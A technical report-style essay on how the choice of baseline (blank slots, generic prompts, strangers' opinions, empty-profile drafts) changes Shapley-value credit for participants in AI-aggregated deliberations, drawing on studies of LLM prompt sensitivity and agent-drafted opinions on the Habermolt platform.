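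| Points particular to this group | 4 | Never | Never |
| Baseline score | | 4 | 5 |

The difference of one claim results from two gains and one loss. The two claims that strangers often make probably come from the pool, because the model doesn't produce them from the question alone. The three general principles probably come from the prior, but the strangers may have written them too. The researcher can check this by reading the strangers' opinions.

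The call for further review shows why it helps to have both baselines. The model includes this call by default and drops it when given three strangers' opinions, but the call appears in the final statement. The random-opinion baseline therefore credits it to the participants, while the generic-prompt baseline would credit it to no one. The participants may have asked for a review, or they may have left the model enough room to return to its default.

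For this comparison, either both prompts should request a compromise or neither should.

### Choosing the pool

Merrick and Taly argue that whoever asks for an explanation should choose the reference inputs deliberately. If grading software gives a student a B+, for example, they suggest comparing the work with A− submissions, because the student probably wants to know what separated it from the next grade. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that drawing references from older men changes the question from a man's risk of death to his risk relative to other older men.

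A narrower comparison may be more relevant but harder to understand. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, one version drew references only from cases whose model outputs fell within a chosen range, much like the A− submissions. This version concentrated the credit on fewer features than any other, but participants tended to find it confusing.

For a deliberation, the most natural pool is the opinions of other groups that answered the same question. These opinions have the same format and come from people recruited in the same way, so the credits measure how a participant's effect differed from a typical participant's. A sample of the wider public gives a different comparison, especially if the participants have something in common.

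Suppose that A, B and C are tenants who all ask for longer leases, as would 90% of the tenants in other groups but only 10% of the public. The aggregator includes any request that at least one person makes. With three strangers from other tenants' groups, the request appears in 99.9% of baseline statements (1 − 0.1³), so the participants get almost no credit for it. With three strangers from the public, it appears in 27% (1 − 0.9³), and the participants share credit for the remaining 0.73 of a claim. Drawing strangers from the public is better for measuring what the tenants contributed together, and drawing them from other tenants' groups is better for measuring what set one tenant apart from the rest.

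Group size also matters. If one person in ten wants longer leases, the chance that at least one of 20 strangers from the public asks for them is 88%, so under the same rule that view would earn little credit in a large group.

Text on an unrelated subject, such as opinions about speed limits, would add no common views about housing. But the aggregator might then write about speed limits, or point out that the opinions don't answer the question. Merrick and Taly found a similar problem when explaining a model's prediction of one person's income. They drew each reference value uniformly from its whole range, so nearly every reference person had investment income. Almost all the credit then went to the person's lack of it, although over 90% of people in the data had none either. Meaningless text, such as random tokens, causes other problems.

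Whichever pool the researcher draws from, it should exclude the group's own opinions. Otherwise a copy of B's opinion could end up in B's slot and hide B's effect.

The number of opinions should also stay fixed. If A's group has three members and the baseline uses opinions from five strangers, the aggregator has more material to combine and may write a more general statement. The change in score would then reflect the number of opinions as well as their content.

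Length can have a similar effect. If A wrote 200 words and the average stranger wrote 30, some of A's credit may come from writing more. Drawing strangers' opinions that are about as long as A's removes this effect, but it also removes any credit for the effort of writing a fuller answer. An organiser who wants to reward that effort should keep the number of opinions fixed and let their length vary.

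The researcher must also decide whether to draw strangers one at a time or as whole groups. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two values that are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. Their product averages 0.5 if the researcher draws the values as a pair, but 0.25 if separately. The same would happen with an aggregator that included a claim only when two people made it. If members of past groups tended to agree, for example because each group came from one town, drawing strangers separately would lower the baseline for such claims. Whole groups are the better reference if the real group was formed in the same way.

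The Habermas Machine's public data could provide a pool of replacement opinions. For a question that several groups answered, a researcher could replace an absent member's opinion with one of similar length from another group. The participants were all in the UK, so the pool would suit a British deliberation on the same question better than one held elsewhere. Outside researchers would need a different model as the aggregator, since DeepMind hasn't released Chinchilla.

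### Credit for ordinary views

B has reason to object to a credit of zero. The statement includes what B asked for, and B gets nothing only because many other people would have asked for it too.

Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that recommends only applicants who are male and good at lifting, so the two traits have the same role. Of the applicants, 90% are men and 50% are good lifters. Consider a man who lifts well, with references drawn from the other applicants. The model recommends half of them, so v(∅) is 0.5. Making the reference applicants male leaves the average at 0.5, while making them good lifters raises it to 0.9. Being male therefore gets a credit of (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05, and lifting gets (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45. The low credit for being male hides that the model rejects every woman.

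In a deliberation, the same calculation would give people with common views less credit than people with unusual ones, even if the aggregator treated all opinions alike. Participants who knew this would have a reason to write an unusual opinion.

The usual reply is that these credits measure distinctive influence. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on social science research which found that people explain events by contrast, asking why one thing happened instead of another. B's zero correctly answers one such question, which is whether the statement would have been different if a random person from the pool had taken B's place.

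This is a good defence of the calculation, but it doesn't justify telling B that their opinion didn't count. A voter on the winning side of a landslide could also have stayed at home without changing the result, and we still count that vote the same as any other. B may be asking whether the aggregator gave their opinion the same weight as everyone else's, and a comparison with strangers who agree with B doesn't show that.

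An organiser who wants to give more credit to common views could draw equally from each position in the pool, regardless of its popularity. In the hiring example, weighting men and women equally, and good and poor lifters equally, gives each trait a credit of 0.375. With opinions, however, someone first has to sort the pool into positions, and splitting "subsidies with conditions" into two categories would double its share of the draws.

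### What repeated draws can establish

Since the method requires many draws, the researcher can use them to estimate how uncertain each credit is. Following Merrick and Taly's result, the researcher calculates everyone's Shapley values for each set of strangers, with that set as a fixed baseline, then averages each participant's values over all the sets. The 95% interval for a participant's credit is that average plus or minus 1.96 · SD/√R, where SD is the standard deviation of the participant's values and R is the number of sets. If A's values average 3 with a standard deviation of 2 over 100 sets, the interval is 3 ± 0.39.

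A hundred draws may not be enough. When Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of hourly bicycle rentals using 100 reference inputs, the hour of the day received a credit of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. When they used the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1.

The average can also hide large effects that cancel out. In the same example, the hour had an average credit of only about 3 rentals but had the largest effect of any feature in over 60% of individual comparisons. It raised the prediction relative to some reference hours and lowered it relative to others. B's zero could arise the same way if half the strangers were worse substitutes for B and half were better. The organiser should therefore look at the spread of B's values before concluding that B made no difference.

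Repeated draws also provide a significance test. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, developed one for features with conditional draws, and the counting works the same way with strangers from a pool. To test A, keep the opinions of B and C, put K strangers in A's slot one at a time, and score each statement. Then run the aggregator again with A's real opinion. This must be a new run, because the final statement would match itself perfectly. The p-value is

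p = (1 + number of strangers who score at least as high as A) / (K + 1)

If it makes no difference whose opinion is in the slot, A's new run has no better chance of the top score than any of the others. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 strangers. The results for the three participants might look like this:

| Participant tested | Score with their own opinion | Average score with 19 strangers | Strangers scoring at least as high | p |
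|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 19 | 1.00 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0.15 |

C's opinion raises the average by three claims, but the result isn't significant at the 0.05 level because two of the 19 strangers did as well. More draws may not help, because the p-value is in effect an estimate of how easily someone else could have replaced C. If a tenth of the pool would do as well as C, it will settle near 0.1 however many strangers the researcher tries.

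A different test can show whether C's opinion changes the output at all. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) generate many outputs from an original prompt and a changed one to allow for variation between runs. They measure how similar the original outputs are to each other and to the new ones. They then shuffle all the outputs between the two sets many times and count how often the difference is at least as large as it was before shuffling.

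To test C, one set of statements would use C's opinion and the other would use a different stranger's opinion each time. Using the same stranger's opinion would only compare C with that person. A non-significant result would mean only that the test found no difference in meaning with the chosen similarity measure, and the wording could still have changed.

A statistically significant effect can still be small. Teneggi and colleagues note that any positive effect, however small, gets the lowest possible p-value if each score in their test is averaged over enough draws. Reports should therefore give the size of the credit as well as its p-value.

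Testing everyone also produces false positives. If nobody in a group of 100 had any effect, about five would still pass at the 0.05 level on average. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0005. With Teneggi's method, testing each participant would then require at least 1,999 strangers, and testing the whole group would require about 200,000 runs of the aggregator.

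## Placeholder, empty string and random tokens compared in one experiment

The studies described so far use different models, tasks and scores as well as different baselines, so they can't isolate the effect of the baseline. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) varied only what replaces the missing text. The experiment, in its November 2026 version, concerns simulated customers rather than group statements. Market researchers now ask language models which product they prefer and treat the answers as if people had given them. Mohammadi wanted to know how much these answers depend on the products and how much on the wording of the question.

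### The word game

The main example is a choice between two flights from Chicago to Atlanta. Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes two. The model has to reply with just "A" or "B". Varying the two prices and the two travel times gives sixteen versions of the question.

In what Mohammadi calls the word game, the players are the pieces of the prompt. Each word is a player, and so is each line break and each price or travel time with its unit, which makes 49 in total. An underscore replaces each absent word, so the baseline is a prompt with underscores in place of all its words. The score is the log-odds of answering "A":

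f = ln [ p(A) / p(B) ]

The score is zero when the two answers are equally likely and positive when A is more likely. A coalition's value is its score minus the baseline's. Because 49 players form too many coalitions to test them all, Mohammadi estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the players, which takes up to 50,000 prompts per question.

A word's credit is positive if it pushes the answer towards A and negative if it pushes it towards B. Mohammadi adds up the absolute values of the credits so that opposite credits don't cancel. The attribute share is the fraction of this total that comes from the prices and travel times. When Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, answered the question above, the four prices and travel times had credits of 0.19, −0.03, −0.20 and −0.37. Their absolute values add up to 0.79, or 11.2% of the total. If all 49 pieces had equal credit, the share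 would be 4/49, or 8.2%.

Unlike the baseline share, the attribute share divides only the credit that the players received, so it doesn't measure how much of the answer the baseline would have produced by itself.

### What changed with the baseline

Mohammadi tested other baselines and scores on one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, using all sixteen flight questions. The last two columns compare the 784 individual credits (49 for each question) with those in the first row.

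| Replacement for an absent word | Score | Median attribute share | Credits with the same sign | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underscore | Log-odds | 19.1% | – | – |
| Empty string | Log-odds | 24.6% | 556 | 0.67 |
| Random tokens (five draws) | Log-odds | 19.4% to 23.3% | 554 to 586 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Underscore | Probability of A | 16.4% | 695 | 0.94 |
| Underscore | Logarithm of that probability | 24.2% | 684 | 0.94 |

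The prices and travel times receive a minority of the credit in every row, so Mohammadi's main finding doesn't depend on the underscore. The paper concludes that the placeholder and the scale "barely move the share". This slightly understates the placeholder's effect, since the share is more than a quarter higher with the empty string than with underscores. The shares for the five sets of random tokens also differ by up to 3.9 percentage points, although all five sets are meaningless, so one random draw is not enough.

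The individual credits are much less stable. Between 25% and 29% of them change sign when the baseline changes. Some of this is probably noise, because many credits are close to zero and Qwen's scores can vary by up to 0.31 log-odds with technical settings such as which prompts are processed together. An organiser who saw the same pattern in a deliberation might be able to report a fairly stable total for the participants but not tell any one of them whether they had more influence than their neighbour.

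### Why underscores aren't neutral

Mohammadi describes the row of underscores as "a defined baseline, not a neutral respondent". A model may react strongly to the underscores themselves, and it may guess the missing words from those that remain. A prompt missing most of its words is also unlike ordinary text, so the model's response to it may not reflect its usual behaviour.

This baseline was far from neutral for Muse Glimmer, as we can calculate from the model's credits. On the complete question, the model gave Flight A a probability of 0.438, or −0.25 in log-odds. Its 49 credits, listed in the paper's appendix, add up to about −3.39. Credits sum to the complete prompt's log-odds minus the baseline's, so the baseline's log-odds must have been about 3.14, a 96% probability of answering "A" to a prompt that mentions no flights.

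This preference for A probably explains why the "B." at the end of the instruction got the most credit (−1.30), more than any price or travel time. Adding it to the underscores moved the log-odds by −4.94, enough to make B the likelier answer. The letter would have moved the log-odds less if the baseline had started near zero.

It also helps explain why small credits change sign so easily. If only the empty coalition's score fell from 3.14 to 0, each credit would rise by 3.14/49, or 0.064. About half of Muse Glimmer's credits are within that distance of zero, so the negative ones among them would become positive.

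Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, had already argued that unfamiliar baselines distort credits. If a model has never seen a placeholder in training, its response depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. They removed random words from the inputs of two older text classifiers in five ways and measured the loss of accuracy, reasoning that a more familiar replacement should do less damage. The two best methods were hiding words from the model's attention and replacing them with a special mask token. With one model, replacing words with a vector of zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token did.

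Plausible words chosen by another model often scored more than 10 points below the best method. This result is less damaging to random-opinion baselines than it seems, because if a replacement turns a positive film review into a negative one, the classifier should change its answer, but the test counts that change as an error.

When Hase and colleagues also trained the classifiers on inputs with missing words, the differences between methods almost disappeared. Most language models have no such training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that models that write one token after another never learn to read padding or zeros as an absence of information. The model in that paper learns by filling in masked tokens, so it does learn to read a mask as missing information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) calls a mask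 token a "clean and consistent baseline" for language models in general, but that seems too optimistic for ordinary language models.

The alternative is to replace text with other natural text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attribution, recommends baselines that fit the context, such as replacing the name "Dave" with "Sarah". Mohammadi's second method, the edit game, is similar. Its players are ten small changes to the complete question, such as writing "Option" instead of "Flight", plus a change in price. Every coalition is therefore a question a researcher might really ask.

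The results of the two games match poorly on which parts of the prompt matter. Mohammadi compared the size of each wording edit's credit with the total size of the credits of the words it touched. The median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27, depending on the model. Both games can be right because they measure different things, but a word's credit against underscores is a poor guide to what would happen if someone rephrased it. An opinion's credit against a blank could be an equally poor guide to the effect of replacing it with a stranger's opinion.

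### Grouping the players

Regrouping the words changed the attribute share far more than any baseline did. With ten players, where "costs $200" counts as one player, Qwen's median share rose from 19.1% to 40.8%. With five players, one for each of the four values and one for all the other words, it rose to 64.7%.

There are two reasons for this. A price grouped into the same player as "costs" also gets that word's credit. And when words that push in opposite directions are grouped into one player, their effects cancel before the calculation takes absolute values. In Muse Glimmer's answer, the absolute credits of the 45 other pieces sum to about 6.2, but their signed credits sum to −3.0. Replacing those credits with their signed sum would raise the attribute share from 11% to 21% with no change in the model's behaviour.

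A real regrouping also changes how the formula divides joint effects, so the share can fall. Mohammadi constructs an example with one attribute and two other players in which merging the other two lowers the share from 40% to 37.5%.

In a deliberation, the natural choice is to treat each participant's whole opinion as one player. If an organiser instead split opinions into sentences and added up the absolute values of their credits, people with both positively and negatively credited sentences would gain an advantage. Adding the signed credits avoids this problem, but the totals can still differ from those of a game between whole opinions.

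### A "neutral" sentence that changed the answer

Mohammadi also tested personas, descriptions of the person the model should simulate. Without a persona, Google's Gemma 4 12B chose the cheaper flight in the example with a probability of 0.915. Adding only "You are a consumer" lowered the probability to 0.562, yet that sentence received about 1% of the credit.

Both numbers can be right. The probabilities compare two complete questions, while the Shapley value averages over many prompts in which most of the question is missing and the persona has little to act on. The sentence also changed the effect of other words, as the question's attribute share rose from 21.2% to 33.5%. The baselines differ too, because the probability of 0.915 comes from a prompt with no persona message, whereas the word game keeps the message but replaces its words with underscores.

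The persona result shows that adding "You are a citizen" or "You are a neutral mediator" to a generic prompt may change the baseline statement, even if the added sentence has a small Shapley value. The organiser should generate baseline statements with and without the sentence and compare them directly.

Adding five blank lines after the question lowered the same model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593, almost as much as the persona did. Deleting opinions from a template can easily leave blank lines, so a baseline may differ from the other prompts in formatting as well as content.

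The same wording change can have opposite effects in equivalent prompts, which is another reason to run a baseline prompt in several phrasings. Mohammadi inserted "only" before the lower price in 1,024 equivalent versions of the flight question. With Muse Glimmer, this raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 347 versions, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

### From words to opinions

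The choice of baseline could matter less for a group statement than it did in the word game, because five blank lines could change an answer from A to B and still leave the statement's main arguments intact. It could also matter more, because an aggregator with blank slots can respond in many more ways, including by refusing. The word game can't show a refusal, because it considers only the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescales them to add up to one. For one complete question, Gemma 4 12B gave the two letters a combined probability of only 5%.

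Words also depend on one another more than people's opinions do. "$200" means little without "costs" and "Flight A", but one participant's opinion on housing subsidies still makes sense without another's. The credit assigned to participants may therefore be more stable than the credit assigned to words.

No published experiment seems to make the same comparison for group statements or summaries. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, where they measured how much each part of an article contributed to a model's summary of it. They varied the score rather than the baseline. In their automated tests, scores based on the model's own probabilities gave the most consistently good explanations. But when they surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners, more of them thought a score based on similarity of meaning explained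 the summary better. An experiment on baselines would therefore need to keep the score fixed, and couldn't rely on readers' impressions to decide which baseline was right.

Researchers in other fields sometimes report two baselines together. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) divides a prediction among six kinds of patient data, once using average values as the baseline and once using a sample of real participants. The results differed for a method that fills gaps in a patient's data with averages, presumably because replacing an average with the same average changes nothing. The missing data would therefore get no credit under the average baseline.

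The same test would be practical for small deliberations. A group of five has 32 coalitions. The full group's statement doesn't depend on the baseline, so each new way of filling absent participants' slots requires statements for only the other 31, repeated enough times to average out random variation. Researchers could then check whether the new baseline changes the participants' total, their individual credits or their ranking.

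## Habermolt: when a model has also drafted the opinions

The calculations so far have treated the submitted opinions as the participants' own words. On Habermolt, the platform that Low and colleagues built, an AI agent writes each user's opinion. A model's prior can therefore influence the collective statement twice, first through the opinions and then through the aggregator. With a baseline that accounts only for the aggregator, the prior's influence through the opinions is attributed to the participants.

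This can also happen when organisers ask people to write for themselves. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran short surveys about privacy with 250 people and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted answers. The share of respondents they suspected of using AI ranged from under 10% on the recruitment platform Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk.

### How Habermolt produces an opinion

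A user's agent interviews them and keeps what it learns in a free-text profile. In autonomous mode, the agent checks on a schedule for open deliberations, joins those for which it judges its profile sufficient, and writes an opinion of two to four sentences without contacting the user. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and it then interviews them on that topic before writing. Some users also run their own agents elsewhere, with any model and prompt, and submit opinions through the platform's interface.

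The agents also do much of the aggregator's work, since they can propose group statements and each agent ranks all the proposals. The platform then picks a winner by the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does. To test what would have happened without one user, a researcher would therefore have to remove that user's opinion, their agent's ranking and any statement the agent proposed.

### Similar opinions from different people

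Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

| How the opinion was produced | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomously | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an externally hosted agent | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had a "substantial" profile, but the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. The instruction in Habermolt's prompt for agents to state a clear position in the first sentence may also have encouraged similar openings.

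The externally hosted agents did not produce more varied opinions, which they should have done if the similarity came from one model's habits. However, the researchers could only presume that these agents used a wider range of models. Opinions from longer profiles were slightly more similar to the others (the correlation between profile length and similarity was +0.15), possibly because users with long profiles have more in common.

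The interview result is promising but rests on 33 opinions, and people willing to do an interview may have more distinctive views. Similar opinions can also come from users who agree, not only from the model's prior. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what an agent would write with no information about its user.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for survey answers. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 people's answers to over 500 earlier questions and had it predict their responses in 19 new studies. They then repeated the test but gave the model less information.

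| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between predicted and real answers, with distance measured as a fraction of the response scale. With no information about the person, the model achieved 88% of the full profile's improvement over random answers (0.105 out of 0.119). Measured by correlation, it achieved only about 40%, and only because some participants saw different versions of a question. The profiles therefore did more to distinguish people than to bring the predictions closer to their answers. Predictions from full profiles were also closer to predictions made with no profile (an average distance of 0.175) than to the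 real answers (0.252).

### What happens to the baselines

Suppose that the 36 opinions with the same opening all make a claim that the agents' model would have made for anyone. Any one of them is enough to put the claim in the group's statement, and the other 18 opinions don't contain it. If the baseline statement doesn't contain it either, each of the 36 users gets a Shapley value of 1/36 for the claim, so together they get full credit for something the model supplied. Their leave-one-out effects are all zero, but that is true of any duplicated point, so it doesn't identify the model as the source.

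Whether a baseline removes this claim from the participants' credit depends on how the researcher produces it:

| Baseline | Credit for the claim |
|---|---|
| Value fixed at zero | Goes to the participants |
| Empty input | Goes to the participants, unless the aggregator makes the claim when the slots are blank |
| Generic prompt | Goes to the participants, unless the aggregator makes the claim by default |
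| Random opinions written by people | Goes to the participants, unless the claim is common in the pool or the aggregator adds it |
| Random opinions written by other users' agents | Goes mostly to no one, because the replacements usually contain the claim too |

A generic prompt is more likely to catch the claim if the same model writes both the opinions and the group's statement. But a model can have different defaults in the two roles. Habermolt's opinion prompt forbids hedging and presenting both sides, while its statement prompt asks for common ground.

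The last row comes closest to solving the problem, but like any random-opinion baseline, it gives little credit for common views. The researcher couldn't tell whether the replacement opinions contained the claim because people agreed with it or because the model wrote it for everyone.

### Attribution in two stages

An empty-profile draft can separate these explanations. In the first stage, the researcher runs each user's agent again with the same model, question and prompt, but with a blank profile. Claims in both drafts are ones the model would have made anyway, and claims found only in the real draft probably depend on the profile. Both drafts can vary between runs, so the researcher should generate several of each.

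In the second stage, the researcher attributes the collective statement, replacing each absent participant's opinion with one the model drafts from an empty profile. The empty-profile baseline is the statement produced when every participant is absent.

Suppose agents wrote the opinions of A, B and C in the invented example, and the empty-profile baseline contains seven of the final statement's ten claims. A's profile adds two more, C's adds one and B's adds none, regardless of which other profiles are included.

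| Credit | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the generic-prompt baseline | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| With the empty-profile baseline | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Difference | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Half of the participants' original credit came from having drafts that the model could have written for anyone. Some of the difference may also come from giving the aggregator three texts instead of none. B loses all credit because B's draft had no effect beyond that of an empty-profile draft.

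*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) explains why the two stages give different answers. In its example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, and both affect whether a pavement is slippery. A method that considers only direct causes gives the season no credit, while one that starts from the original cause gives it all the credit. Shapley Flow instead assigns credit to each link in the chain. On Habermolt, the link from the draft to the group's statement carries the influence of both the user and the model, so the researcher also has to examine the link from the profile to the draft.

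Dividing each draft's credit among the inputs that shaped it would take less computation. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) passes credit back through a chain of models in this way, keeping the total the same at each step. With text, however, a profile that supplied a third of a draft's claims may have supplied the only claim that reached the group's statement. Running the aggregator again with the substitute drafts avoids this problem.

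Habermolt's prompt instructs an agent to say that it has no clear position if the profile gives no signal, so an empty profile should produce an abstention. An empty-profile baseline would therefore hide the model's prior, just as a refusal does when an aggregator receives blank slots. The researcher could remove the instruction from every run, but would have to check that the drafts from real profiles stayed much the same.

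Comparing a draft with one written from a blank profile also doesn't reveal stereotyping. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 profiles from real respondents to a European survey and had two models answer as those people. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for someone with the same profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the real person's answer. If an agent reads that its user is a retired farmer and writes what it expects retired farmers to think, the draft will differ from the blank-profile draft, and the user will get credit for the model's guess. A third draft, based only on the user's demographic facts, would help identify such guesses.

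Finally, the profile depends on what the agent asked. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a parent discussing a social media ban for under-15s. A question about children's mental health leads the parent towards supporting the ban, while one about whether the state should control what teenagers do online leads the same parent towards opposing it. Neither stage would detect this influence, because both take the profile as given.

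### Agents in human groups

Some deliberations will mix human-written and agent-written opinions. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how the proportion of agents affects the language a group settles on. In each session, 24 players described the same abstract shape in one sentence, over 40 rounds with changing partners. After each round, they saw their partner's description and earned more if the two were similar. The agents all used the same Qwen model and spoke for themselves, not for users.

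| Agents | Humans | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.751 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.534 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.725 |

A few agents helped the group converge, while larger minorities disrupted it. With 18 agents the group converged again, but on different content, using words such as "triangle" and "square" where the group with three agents had used "rabbit" and "sit".

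To measure the agents' influence on wording, the researchers took the words that lasted through the final five rounds and counted who had used them soon after they first appeared. They adjusted for the number of agents and humans, so a score of 50% means that agents and humans had equal influence per participant. With eight agents, the agents' score was 60.7%, which means that soon after the lasting words appeared, each agent used them about one and a half times as often as each human, on average. The score is not the share of the words that agents supplied.

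A similar score for concepts, based on groups of descriptions with related meanings, was only about 36% with eight agents but reached 100% with 18. It therefore took a smaller proportion of agents to influence the group's vocabulary than to influence its ideas. An organiser who only looked for typical AI phrases could miss the change in ideas.

The exact proportions are unlikely to carry over to other settings. The participant numbers imply only one group for each proportion, so a single group's early liking for "rabbit" could have affected the results. Unlike people stating political opinions, players were also paid to match one another, which gave them a reason to drop their own descriptions. They didn't necessarily like the description they converged on. The groups with three and 18 agents both converged strongly, but humans in the group with 18 agreed less with the final description.

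### Authorship and endorsement

B could reasonably object to a credit of zero by saying, "I read the draft and approved it, so it's my opinion." People who sign a petition usually didn't write it, but we still count their signatures.

There is also evidence that people sincerely adopt AI drafts. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs on political issues and then edit AI versions until these reflected their views. The writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

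Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and the paragraphs they accepted changed how they came across. Readers who didn't know which texts involved AI rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and formed more similar impressions of different writers on 22 of 29 measures. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet a second group who were warned about such effects didn't edit more or choose the AI version less. Approval is therefore good evidence that a person accepts a text, but weak evidence that it says what they would have said.

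The distortion was smaller when the model had more of the writer's own words. Across 20 measures, it averaged 10.5 points when the model received only a rating of agreement, 10.2 with bullet points, and about 5 or 6 with a full paragraph. An organiser who wants opinions to stay close to the writers' views should therefore ask each writer for a paragraph, even if an agent will rewrite it.

Most opinions on Habermolt don't even have explicit approval. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the platform, only eight had revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. The few recorded complaints suggest that users who look may find something to correct. One user changed a description of AI as "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure, and others added positions that the agent had left out.

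Organisers could avoid relying on approval by recording people's positions before an agent writes anything. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate on behalf of simulated people how to divide a budget among four priorities. The researchers measured influence as the similarity between the group's budget and the one each simulated person wanted beforehand, with 100 meaning identical. This score has no baseline either. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the agents would divide the money equally whatever anyone wanted, that person still scores 80.

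However, the researchers also assigned the agents' traits at random, so differences between conditions don't depend on that default. Across 5,947 deliberations, people had more influence if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Claude Opus 5 also gave people more influence than the four other models tested. Two people with the same views could therefore get different results because of their agents, and an empty-profile baseline that used each person's own agent would not reveal an agent's advantage.

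It makes sense to measure authorship and endorsement separately. For authorship, the two-stage calculation estimates how much of the statement depended on what a user told their agent. For endorsement, an organiser could show the user two unlabelled drafts, one their agent wrote for them and one written from an empty profile, and ask whether they accept each. If B accepts both, B has endorsed the opinion submitted in their name, even though the agent would have written much the same for anyone.

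## What each baseline measures and which to use when a participant objects

To tell a participant how much they influenced the statement, an organiser needs a baseline to compare it with. The table lists the main choices. Its last column gives the number of aggregator runs for a group of five, assuming 20 draws of any baseline text or set of substitute drafts and 100 sets of strangers' opinions.

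| Baseline | Question it answers | What the baseline share contains | How it fails | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value fixed at zero | How should a sum be divided among those who took part? | Nothing | Participants get credit for whatever the model added | 31 |
| Empty input | What does this system write when nobody submits an opinion? | Default text, invented opinions or nothing | A refusal hides the prior | 51 |
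| Generic prompt | What would the model have written from the question alone? | The prior, including the effect of the question and instructions | The instructions change along with the opinions | 51 |
| Random opinions | What difference did it make that these people took part and not others? | The prior and the views common in the pool | Common views earn little, and the pool decides which views are common | 3,101 |
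| Empty-profile drafts | How much did the statement depend on what users told their agents? | The prior, from both the drafting and the aggregating | Abstentions hide the prior, and stereotyped drafts still earn credit | 621, plus the drafts |

Most of this computation comes from dividing credit among individuals. Estimating the baseline share requires only the final statement and the baseline statement, so an organiser using a generic prompt can do it in 21 runs, however many people took part.

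Naudot and colleagues calculate that individual credits for n participants require about 2ⁿ runs if the program stores each coalition's output, and about n times as many if it doesn't. Twenty participants have over a million coalitions. The researchers also tested a method that needs fewer runs. It calculates Shapley values among a few neighbours in the list at a time, while everyone else stays in the prompt. With 20 participants and three neighbours at a time, it takes at most 144 runs. But two people who make the same difference to every coalition can get different credits because of their places in the list. The method also never empties the prompt, so it can't measure the model's share.

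*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, July 2026 version), which divides the value of review summaries among the reviews, offers a more suitable shortcut. It groups similar texts, calculates Shapley values for the groups, and splits each group's credit equally among its members. Twenty opinions in five groups would need only 32 coalitions, including the empty one, so the organiser can still use a measured baseline.

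### Whether one baseline is correct

The generic prompt is a strong candidate for the standard baseline. Participants didn't write the question or choose the model, so a baseline that includes both isolates the aggregator's contribution. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single baseline only when there is an "informative reference". The model's own answer to the question is informative in this sense, because the organiser could have published it without consulting anyone.

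Random opinions keep the prompt normal, so a change in the output can't come from a change of task. They also match practice, since the organiser often invites a reserve when somebody drops out.

A single deliberation has several realistic alternatives, so asking what would have happened otherwise does not identify one correct baseline. If B falls ill, a reserve takes B's place. If nobody volunteers, the organiser cancels the event and there is no statement. If the organiser is still deciding whether to consult people, the alternative is the model's own answer. In the invented example with A, B and C, these three comparisons give B credits of 0, 2.83 and 1.5, and none is a mistake.

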